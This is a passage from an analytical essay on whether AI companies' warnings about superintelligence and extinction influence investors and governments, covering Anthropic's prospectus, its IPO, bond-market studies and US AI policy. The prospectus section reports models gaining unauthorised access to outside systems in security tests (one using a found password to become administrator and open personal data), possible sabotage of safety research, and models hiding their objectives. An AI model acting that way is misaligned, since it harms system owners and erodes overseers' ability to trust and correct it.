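Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is more informative than anything Altman said on stage, because both companies negotiated it and had something to lose. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so it had a strong interest in how the two companies defined the term. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had tied this vague goal to $100 billion in profits, which OpenAI was nowhere near earning. The AI Now Institute criticises this definition. In October 2025 the companies revised the agreement to require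 an independent panel of experts to confirm any announcement of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached.

Microsoft evidently thought AGI was plausible enough to negotiate over, but it may have thought the chance was small. A company will pay lawyers to guard against even a 1% chance of losing something so valuable.

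OpenAI dropped the limit on returns in the same month and gave its investors ordinary shares. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made part of its promised investment conditional on a restructuring. SoftBank may have hoped for returns above the limit, but ordinary shares are also easier to value and sell.

Anthropic's 2023 presentation to investors appealed to their fear of missing a race. TechCrunch, which obtained the presentation that April, reported that Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic said such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy" and predicted that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. If the passages TechCrunch quoted are typical, Anthropic pitched investors on AI's power and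 the advantage of being first, rather than on its dangers.

The strongest evidence that investors will pay for a distant promise comes from companies with nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Investors valued the company at $5 billion that September and $32 billion the following April. Revenue cannot explain those valuations, but Sutskever's reputation might, since he had helped make some of the most important discoveries in the field. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former head of technology, raised $2 billion in July 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, which investors valued at $12 billion before it had released anything. She talked mainly about AI that people could understand and adapt to their own needs, so a founder with the right record could raise billions without promising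 superintelligence.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of share sales. The company published the document on 26 October. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012.

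The length of a company's risk factors is weak evidence that it is warning of catastrophe. Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker not known for such warnings, used 50,400 words for its risk factors. Anthropic stands out for the content of its warnings, and Mills calls it the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes".

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's central sentence, in which Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers fail to take appropriate precautions. Anthropic adds that the danger would be greatest if people misused such systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

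Other passages are more specific:

- Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.
- Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including research on safety. A model with the wrong goals could therefore damage the work meant to catch it, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports.
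- Models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they are behaving as intended.
- A catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer could pay, and perhaps more than the whole insurance industry could.

The last of these is the most useful to an investor. A disaster that investors survive could still cost more than the insurers can cover. The company would then have to pay the rest, and its shares might become worthless. This is one of the few cases where the danger of AI gives an investor a reason to choose another kind of business, such as a supermarket.

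#### What the law rewards

American law encourages companies to disclose too much, so it would be a mistake to read the risk factors as advertising. If a prospectus leaves out something important and the shares fall, buyers can sue the company under the Securities Act of 1933, generally without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. A company that warns of a disaster that never happens faces no comparable penalty.

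Suppose Anthropic's lawyers thought there was a one in a thousand chance that leaving out the sentence about existential risk would lead to a lawsuit costing $10 billion. Including it would save an expected $10 million, and it costs nothing to write. They would include it whether or not the founders believed it, and whether or not it helped sell the shares.

The State of AI, a news site, argues the opposite. It says that Anthropic risked little by talking about existential risk for years, but that the company can be held legally liable for statements in a prospectus. That liability is a good reason to believe the passage about the four models, because Anthropic could get into serious trouble for inventing or misdescribing what it reports there. It is a much weaker reason to believe the sentence about extinction, because nobody can sue Anthropic for being too pessimistic.

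The law cannot be the whole explanation, because it applied equally to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had also invested heavily in AI by the time it went public in June. SpaceX's prospectus devoted 38 of its more than 250 pages to risk factors. Anthropic's past statements probably account for some of the difference, since lawyers can hardly leave the collapse of civilisation out of a prospectus once a chief executive has publicly estimated its probability.

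#### What Anthropic chose to say

The voluntary parts of a prospectus are a better place to look for a sales pitch. In a letter to future shareholders, Anthropic's founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay regards this combination of enormous risk and potential as, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. Anthropic gives the potential more prominence in the opening of the prospectus, where it describes AI as among "the most consequential technologies in human history", says that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach, and predicts that it will change the economy more than electricity or the internet did.

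Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is real, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as a routine one, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal business. Such restraint in a document for prospective investors suggests that Anthropic did not think talk of doom would help sell shares. Lawyers may have insisted on the tone, but the founders could still have said more in their letter.

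Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic is therefore offering investors the self-improving machine that I. J. Good imagined as a source of growth, although its critics and some of its own staff fear such a machine.

#### Warnings just before a sale

In June 2026 the warnings seemed to become more prominent before a sale of shares, as one would expect if companies issued them to make money. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that within a fortnight both companies published warnings about the speed of AI development, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidential papers to go public. Bloomberg reported Anthropic's suggestion that the world might benefit from slowing down, provided that other developers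 agreed and somebody could enforce it.

The coincidence is suggestive, but these companies issue warnings, release models and raise money so often that some overlap is inevitable. Amodei signed the statement on extinction three years before the filing and published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January, months before it. Finding a pattern would require counting the warnings month by month over several years and comparing them with the dates of share sales. A proposal to slow the industry down is also a strange way to attract investors who are paying for growth, unless they assume the slowdown will never happen.

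### How the shares sold

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They soon fell back and closed at just over $97, up 17% on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

At that closing price, Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion, according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026). Constantin says the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion that morning. The two figures are consistent only if the second counts many more shares, such as those employees have a right to receive later. Using the share count implied by Bhuiyan's figure, the opening price would value the company at about $1.5 trillion.

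A first-day rise of 17% is about normal. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who has tracked American share offerings since 1980, puts the average at a little under a fifth. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, found the result disappointing because people had once expected a value of $2 trillion. Tangermann also reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before and that the affair had dampened excitement about AI. Voters had also just elected a Congress likely to be less friendly to data centres. Given these other events, nobody can say how much of the shortfall, if any, was due to the 93 pages of risks.

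The sale shows that Amodei's warnings about extinction didn't drive all investors away, but we can't infer from it what Anthropic would have been worth without them.

### What investors say they care about

In September 2026, after Anthropic staff publicly warned that AI might kill everyone, Peck asked financial professionals whether this bothered them (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, answered "No" and said the end of civilisation did not tend to come up in meetings.

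Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that investors were looking mainly at revenue, because the companies had grown so fast. He thought the publicity was helpful, saying "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow" (the tour on which a company presents itself to potential investors). According to the article, danger might also be good for business, because if AI is a serious threat, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves.

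Warnings about AI can also raise money by leading customers to buy AI for protection, rather than by offering investors a small chance of an enormous prize. This works only for certain dangers. A bank that fears criminals with AI may well buy an AI system to find the holes in its software before they do, but subscribing to Claude would not protect it from human extinction. So the warnings most likely to increase sales are about hackers, who are already a problem, rather than machines that take over the world.

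Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some other investors feared the warnings would lead the White House to take a share of the company, leaving less for everyone else. The fear was plausible, since the US government had taken about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. In the example of the $20 trillion prize, a warning that raised the perceived chance from 2% to 3% would still benefit shareholders if the government then took a fifth of the company for nothing, and they would break even if it took a quarter. A warning that really raised shareholders' estimate of the prize would therefore lose them money overall only if it also made a very large seizure likely.

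Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried that an AI company could make a mistake like CrowdStrike's. In 2024 the security company sent out a faulty software update, and its shares fell sharply. Malek thought an AI company was more likely to lose money this way than through an apocalypse.

Four interviews are too few to show what investors in general think, and two of the four people analyse companies for a living rather than choose investments. None of them spoke for the small investors who could receive up to 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Small investors may give more attention to headlines and less to accounts. People also sometimes misjudge what influences them. An analyst may sincerely say that only revenue matters and still forecast more revenue after years of hearing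 that AI will change everything.

Other professionals who discussed Anthropic's prospects had similar concerns. In June an early investor in the company told Axios that customers were beginning to notice how much they spent on Claude (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* named computing power, energy and customers' trust as the main hurdles. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

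#### Huang's claim that fear deters investment

In January 2026 Huang said on the podcast *No Priors* that about 90% of the messages people heard about AI were about the end of the world. He argued that this scared people away from the investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Bender, by contrast, thinks the same messages attract money.

Huang gave no figures for the missing investment. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned of catastrophe more often than most companies, yet they have raised so much money that it is hard to believe frontier companies are short of capital. He could still be right about smaller companies. A hospital manager who has heard that AI is out of control may put off buying a harmless program that reads X-rays, and the firm that makes it would then struggle to find investors. Huang could also be right in his later suggestion that fear sells security products,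 in which case fear would move money from one part of the industry to another.

#### Revenue as the simpler explanation

Anthropic's sales were growing fast enough to excite investors without any talk of superintelligence. Its run rate, a full year's revenue projected from a shorter period, was $4 billion in July 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year.

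Anthropic announced in September 2025 that investors had valued it at $183 billion, when its run rate had just passed $5 billion. The valuation was up to 37 times its yearly revenue. By the end of its first day of public trading, that ratio had fallen to about 19. In the meantime, Amodei had published his longest warning, employees had talked of everyone dying, and the company's models had become far more capable. The fall suggests that such talk was not the main thing supporting the valuation. But investors usually pay less for each dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger and its growth slows, and the ratio might have fallen further without the warnings.

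Nineteen times revenue is still a high price, and investors who pay it must expect a lot of growth, but they don't have to expect a machine god. A company with $300 billion in annual revenue, less than Google's parent took in during 2024, would be worth $1.5 trillion if it had a 25% profit margin and sold for 20 times its profits.

Tangermann and Mowshowitz disagree about whether Anthropic makes money. Tangermann says that it lost $42 billion in 2025 and is "nowhere near profitable". Mowshowitz calls it profitable, noting that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion to the way accounting treats the rise in the company's own value. If people can read the same accounts so differently, a good story about the future could affect what investors will pay.

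Companies such as Safe Superintelligence had no revenue, so investors could judge them only by their claims about the future and the reputation of the people making those claims. The claims probably matter most when a company is young, and less as it accumulates financial results.

### What happens to bond prices when a new model appears

Researchers can use interest rates to study what investors believe about AI without asking them. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone much richer, because they will have plenty later, or if they expect it to kill everyone. Either belief should make them less willing to lend, which should raise long-term interest rates.

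Andrews and Farboodi measured how the yields on US government bonds, the yearly return a buyer receives, changed around releases of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. They tracked yields from six weeks before each release to six weeks after. To see whether any change was larger than chance would produce, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

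Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. In a narrower window of three weeks on either side, a change this large would occur around random dates only about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. Over the full six weeks the figure is 13%, which is too high to rule out chance. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Yields hardly changed around the other 13.

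The fall in yields is puzzling because the prospect of either great wealth or extinction should raise them. Using a simple economic model, Andrews and Farboodi find that to explain this fall, the average release would have to lower expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (disaster or limitless plenty) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these effects add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points respectively, which they admit seems surprisingly large.

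They also consider other explanations. AI may enrich shareholders, who then save more and put some of their savings into bonds. Or AI may make bonds more attractive to people who own no AI shares and fear for their wages. Or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the price of insurance against an American default did not clearly change. They cannot choose between these explanations, but conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will affect the whole economy.

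*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the exercise with an earlier version of their method and added open models. The sample had 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Fifteen trading days after the release of a closed model, yields on 30-year bonds were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower than expected. After the release of an open model, they were 0.11 to 0.15 points higher than expected. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero.

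That result makes it harder to infer investors' expectations about AI from bond yields. Open and closed models use much the same technology, so if investors were reacting to the approach of AGI, both kinds should move yields in the same direction. Björkegren suggests that investors may care who will profit from AI, or that open models lead more firms to borrow in order to use them. The release dates may also have happened to coincide with other news. The rise after open releases was less certain than the fall after closed ones, and 47 events is a small sample.

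Both studies examine the release of new models, not what executives say about them. A new model gives investors real information about what AI can do, what it costs and who is ahead, and they would react to that even if the company said nothing. The studies also don't show that AI companies gained from the releases. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of Nvidia's shares or in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. As evidence about the machine-god framing, the studies show at most that investors seem willing to believe that AI is important.

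### How to isolate the effect of the claims

The cleanest test would be an experiment in which a researcher sends several thousand professional investors different descriptions of the same AI company. One version would say only that the company makes useful software. A second would add that its technology may transform civilisation, a third that it may destroy civilisation, and a fourth that it may do either. Everything else, including the company's revenue, staff and products, would stay the same. The investors would decide how much real money to commit or whether to request a meeting.

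In a study published in 2017, Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws sent about 4,500 investors emails featuring 21 real start-ups and randomly varied the information in each email. Investors responded strongly to information about the founding team, but not to sales or existing backers. This fits the idea that investors were paying for Sutskever and Murati more than for what they promised.

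If investors offered more after reading that the technology might destroy civilisation than after reading that it was useful software, Bender would have good evidence that warnings sell. If the promise of transformation raised their offers and the danger added nothing, executives would be profiting only from the hopeful half of the claim. Huang would be right if the danger lowered their offers.

Anthropic's shares now trade every day, which makes a second test possible. A researcher could list every prominent warning by its executives, exclude those made within a few days of a new model or financial results, and check whether the shares then did better or worse than those of other technology companies. If the shares typically move by 3% a day for unrelated reasons, the researcher would need about 70 warnings to have a good chance of detecting an average effect of 1%. At Anthropic's first-day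 value, an effect of that size would be worth $13 billion per warning.

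## Do the claims move governments?

Investors can only give an AI company money, but a government can also exempt its data centres from environmental law, keep chips from its foreign rivals, give its products to every civil servant or order it to stop work. Politicians usually need a strong reason to do such things quickly. AI executives and officials have often given them the same reason: whoever builds the strongest AI first will dominate the world, so the country must not slow down.

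### Securitization

Political scientists speak of securitization when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker declares that something of great value, such as a state or a people, will not survive unless somebody acts. An audience must accept this before leaders can take steps that people would not normally tolerate, such as imposing secrecy or suspending ordinary rules. The three scholars called the declaration alone a "securitizing move" because the audience may reject it.

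They used the word "securitizing" whether or not the threat was real, so a president who warns of an invading army is securitizing the invasion even if the tanks have already crossed the border. But they thought it was usually better to deal with a problem through ordinary politics, because in an emergency people stop debating and give their leaders a freer hand.

The argument about AI fits this pattern, but losing the lead in an industry does not normally threaten a country's survival. American firms lost their lead in making television sets without endangering the United States. A Chinese lead in AI would threaten the country's survival only if the winner gained a machine strong enough to impose its will on everyone else. Treating this trade rivalry as a question of survival therefore requires a belief in something like a machine god.

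### The idea of an AI race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, separates the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of an actual race. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes cooperation look naive. An actual race would tempt developers to neglect safety and might lead to armed conflict, and a winner could hold enormous power over everyone else.

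In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that Americans who acted as though there were one might bring it about. Chinese companies have since stayed close behind American ones, by some estimates only about 90 days. The race argument depends on the Chinese government trying to build a superintelligence, which the strength of Chinese companies as competitors does not show.

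Belsunces Gonçalves lists geopolitics among the uncertainties that sustain the promise of AGI. This uncertainty is hard to resolve because few outsiders know what unpublished work Chinese laboratories have.

Warnings of extinction ought to weaken the case for racing. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or slow down. A country scores 10 if it dominates the other and −10 if it is dominated, and both score −100 if there is a catastrophe. A country that races alone is sure to win, but there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but their hurry raises the chance of catastrophe to 15%. The table shows a country's expected score.

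| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0 | −19 |
| Race | −1 | −15 |

A country should slow down if it expects its rival to slow down and race if it expects its rival to race, although both are much worse off if they both race than if they both slow down. If the two risks were halved, to 5% and 7.5%, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

An executive who tells a government that AI might kill everyone, but that the country must not slow down, is therefore also relying on the claim that nobody can persuade the rival to stop. Whether this argument persuades officials depends largely on what they believe about China, and companies have told them a lot about that.

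### What OpenAI and Anthropic requested in March 2025

Early in 2025 the White House invited suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March and OpenAI (2025) a week later. Neither company mentioned extinction. OpenAI referred to China or its ruling party more than 30 times in 15 pages, and Anthropic about six times in 10 pages.

OpenAI presented China as the main danger. It wrote that American companies were approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake them by 2030. It warned that the party could force DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had just impressed the industry, to manipulate its models and hand over users' data. Its list of China's strategic advantages included the AI bills that American states were considering and the copyright rules, in America and allied countries, that limit what companies may use for training.

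Anthropic warned of danger too, including from its own technology. It expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and repeated Amodei's phrase about a country of geniuses. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at helping with some aspects of making biological weapons. It also said that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of the questions testers asked about such weapons, even when the questions were plainly malicious, though it did not think R1 was capable enough to be a security threat. Anthropic also wanted America to remain "dominant over China".

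The two companies' requests overlapped on energy and procurement and differed on almost everything else.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Faster permits, tax credits and loans, new transmission lines, special economic zones | 50 more gigawatts for AI by 2027, faster permits, use of federal land |
| Chip exports | Strict controls on China, but far fewer limits on most other countries | A ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and tighter limits on countries where smuggling is likely |
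| Copyright | Freedom to train on copyrighted works | No request |
| Procurement | Faster security approval, and custom models for classified work | AI help wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video |
| State laws | Relief from state AI rules for companies that cooperate voluntarily | No request |
| Testing | Voluntary cooperation with the government | Government testers now, and compulsory tests if evidence of serious risk appears |

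OpenAI's submission comes closer to securitization. The company called the right to train on copyrighted works "a matter of national security" and said that the race would effectively be over if only Chinese developers had such access. It suggested a national security waiver from the law that requires environmental reviews. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets officials put some orders ahead of other customers', to get turbines and transformers to data centres sooner.

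Anthropic's request was also large, since 50 gigawatts is roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. The company warned that without this power, American developers might have to move abroad, perhaps to authoritarian countries that were already offering them cheap energy.

### What the government did

Trump accepted the premise of a race. In the preface to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, he called it "a national security imperative" for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also quotes Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who said that winning the race was "non-negotiable". Ford (2025) observed in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that this treats dominance in AI as a foundation of national security.

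The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, AGORA's unofficial archive copy) matches the companies' requests most closely on energy. The White House wanted agencies to excuse many data centre projects from full environmental review and to find federal land for data centres and power stations. It went almost as far as Anthropic had asked on procurement, recommending that every federal employee whose work could benefit have access to a frontier language model.

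OpenAI got part of what it wanted on state laws. The White House told agencies to consider withholding some AI funding from states with burdensome rules, but said it should not interfere with "prudent laws". Trump went further that December with an order against state AI laws, while Congress continued to fight over preemption.

Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues note in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that the plan did not address copyright. But Trump said at its launch that a successful AI programme could not pay for every article or book it learned from, and added, "China's not doing it". That is close to OpenAI's argument, though Google had also asked for freedom to train on such works.

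The White House also acknowledged a concern of safety researchers, that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. It proposed a research programme to change that, but the reason it gave was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake.

The plan is not binding, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, but three executive orders that Trump signed alongside it do bind federal agencies. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists them: one speeds up permits for data centres, one promotes exports of American AI, and one is called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In March, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked for the last one.

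### Why a match does not prove influence

Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. In another letter that October, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the government's recognition that AI was critical to the national interest, and asked it to do more. But companies have reasons to tell their staff and investors that they have influence in Washington, and the recommendations could also match the submissions for other reasons.

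The companies were partly telling the government what it already thought. OpenAI began its submission by quoting a January 2025 order in which Trump made it national policy to sustain America's "global dominance" in AI. It said that some of the investment schemes it supported were the administration's own. Anthropic praised Trump for making energy a priority from his first day in office. Some of the same language would therefore be expected in the government's response, whether or not the companies influenced it.

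The White House received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Just Security, a law and policy site, found that the submissions it reviewed converged on energy, export controls and the preemption of state laws. With so many people asking for faster permits, nobody can tell which comments, if any, led the government to speed them up.

Better evidence would come from requests on which the companies disagreed. Meyer (2025) noted in Fortune that the biggest ones had very different ideas about regulation and about how to thwart China. Chips are the clearest case. Anthropic wanted to stop sales of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The government restricted those sales in April 2025, then reversed the restriction in July, shortly before it published the plan, after Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied against it. That December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China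 a more powerful chip, the H200.

Huang had also appealed to American dominance, arguing that China should depend on American chips rather than learn to make its own. The two companies drew opposite conclusions from the same race, and Nvidia, which had offered fewer warnings, prevailed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both proposed changes to a Biden-era rule that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. The administration scrapped the rule in May.

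These cases suggest that officials liked the language of a race but did not take instructions from the companies that used it most. To show that the companies influenced officials, a researcher would need drafts of the plan, records of meetings or officials' accounts of why they changed their minds. Counting phrases such as "AI race" in official documents year by year can show when the language spread, but not who spread it, because executives and officials read the same news. DeepSeek's success in January 2025, for example, would have alarmed officials in Washington even if OpenAI had said nothing about it.

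### A race against Japan

Governments have feared losing an AI race before. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative. Japan had recently announced its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and DARPA's managers used the Japanese project to help persuade Congress to fund the initiative. They promised a driverless military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles.

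The machines never became as intelligent as DARPA had hoped, but the AI Now Institute is a little harsh in calling the programme a failure, because the programme also funded useful work on parallel computing and on vehicles that could follow a road. Japan's project, which the United States had spent years trying to beat, was not close to winning and ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent machines it had promised.

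Nobody needed to warn of extinction to get that money, and the main promoters worked for the government. This weakens the argument that today's officials would be indifferent to an AI race if executives stopped talking about one. The AI Now Institute itself says that both the Biden and Trump administrations have been the industry's "chief enabler", through investment, executive power and a reluctance to regulate.

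### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that believes AI is vital to national defence may also decide that the companies that make it should not control it. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that act with no human involved.

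In February 2026 Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. Anthropic sued. Nolan reports that in August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

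Anthropic told investors that, whatever the outcome, the dispute could seriously damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

If Anthropic hoped its warnings about national security would win the state's favour, they had failed badly by then. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders expected companies to escape oversight once a state regarded their technology as critical to its defence, but in this case the state demanded more control. The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use the models, however, and Anthropic might have refused the same demand even if it had never warned of extinction.

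Officials also probably didn't think Anthropic was close to building something godlike. A government that expected one company to build a "country of geniuses" within a year or two would more likely have tried to take it over than to do without it. Officials may have believed that AI in general was vital and that OpenAI, Google or xAI could supply it just as well.

### The request to pause work on cryptography

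Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on problems that could help break it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that this "spooked" the agency, partly because China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause.

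Anthropic has held back such research since October and Google since November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources. The sources said OpenAI had also paused, but VandeHei was not sure all three companies had complied.

On 2 December the NSA advised everyone to move at once to newer encryption. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings, and that the public was in no immediate danger.

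The NSA is considering stronger measures. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any important finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Formal rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the export of encryption programs.

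This is a much clearer case of securitization than the Action Plan. Governments often require security clearances for secret government work, but they have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

The companies persuaded the NSA with a finding that the agency's mathematicians could check, just as Firefox's developers could check the flaws in their browser. A company that had found nothing could not have faked such a warning for long. There is no sign that Amodei's estimate of the chance of collapse has led a government to stop anything.

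Being believed hurt the companies. One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of research. A critic might reply that the NSA's public alarm, which set off a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, was better publicity than any advertisement. Both may be true, but a company that wanted only the publicity could have published its results and skipped the pause.

Opponents of the restrictions now use the race argument against the government. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Altman was more accommodating, telling an a16z podcast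 that the government "correctly has decided" that it gets to make decisions about such work.

### Trump's change of tone and the talks with China

Trump's statements give little support to the idea that executives can talk a president into fearing AI. On 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that he had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The heads of three frontier companies had signed the statement on extinction more than three years earlier. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

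Either something in those three weeks prompted Trump to create the job, or officials had prepared it earlier. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly played a role" in the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. That is a journalist's inference, and it better explains why Trump chose Clayton than why he created the job. Still, the companies had been reporting their progress on encryption to the NSA since the summer, so Trump's advisers had something more specific to show him than an essay by Amodei.

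The change may also have had a political motive. AI had become an issue in the November elections, and the president, whose party was about to lose both houses of Congress, had reason to appear to be dealing with it. The change was also incomplete. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

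Trump's condition about China again raises the choice between racing and slowing down. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump met Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not say what these were. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

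The talks count against the claim that nobody could persuade China to discuss limits, but they are not yet evidence that either country will slow down. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. A promise to slow down is useful only if each country can check that the other is keeping it, and neither government has said how it would do that.

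## What companies have asked of legislators

A company's position on a bill is better evidence of what it wants than its speeches about danger, especially if it took that position in private. Legislators have to specify who must do what and what happens to anyone who refuses, whereas Trump and Xi could agree on "guardrails" without saying what they were.

### How a claim of vast power shapes a law

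People who believe that AI could save or destroy humanity tend to see a future catastrophe as the main hazard, and they define harm accordingly. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an algorithm wrongly refused loans to 10,000 people and cost each of them $5,000, the damage would be $50 million, a twentieth of the threshold. Another law can deal with the loans, so the definition does harm only if legislators conclude that AI needs no further legislation.

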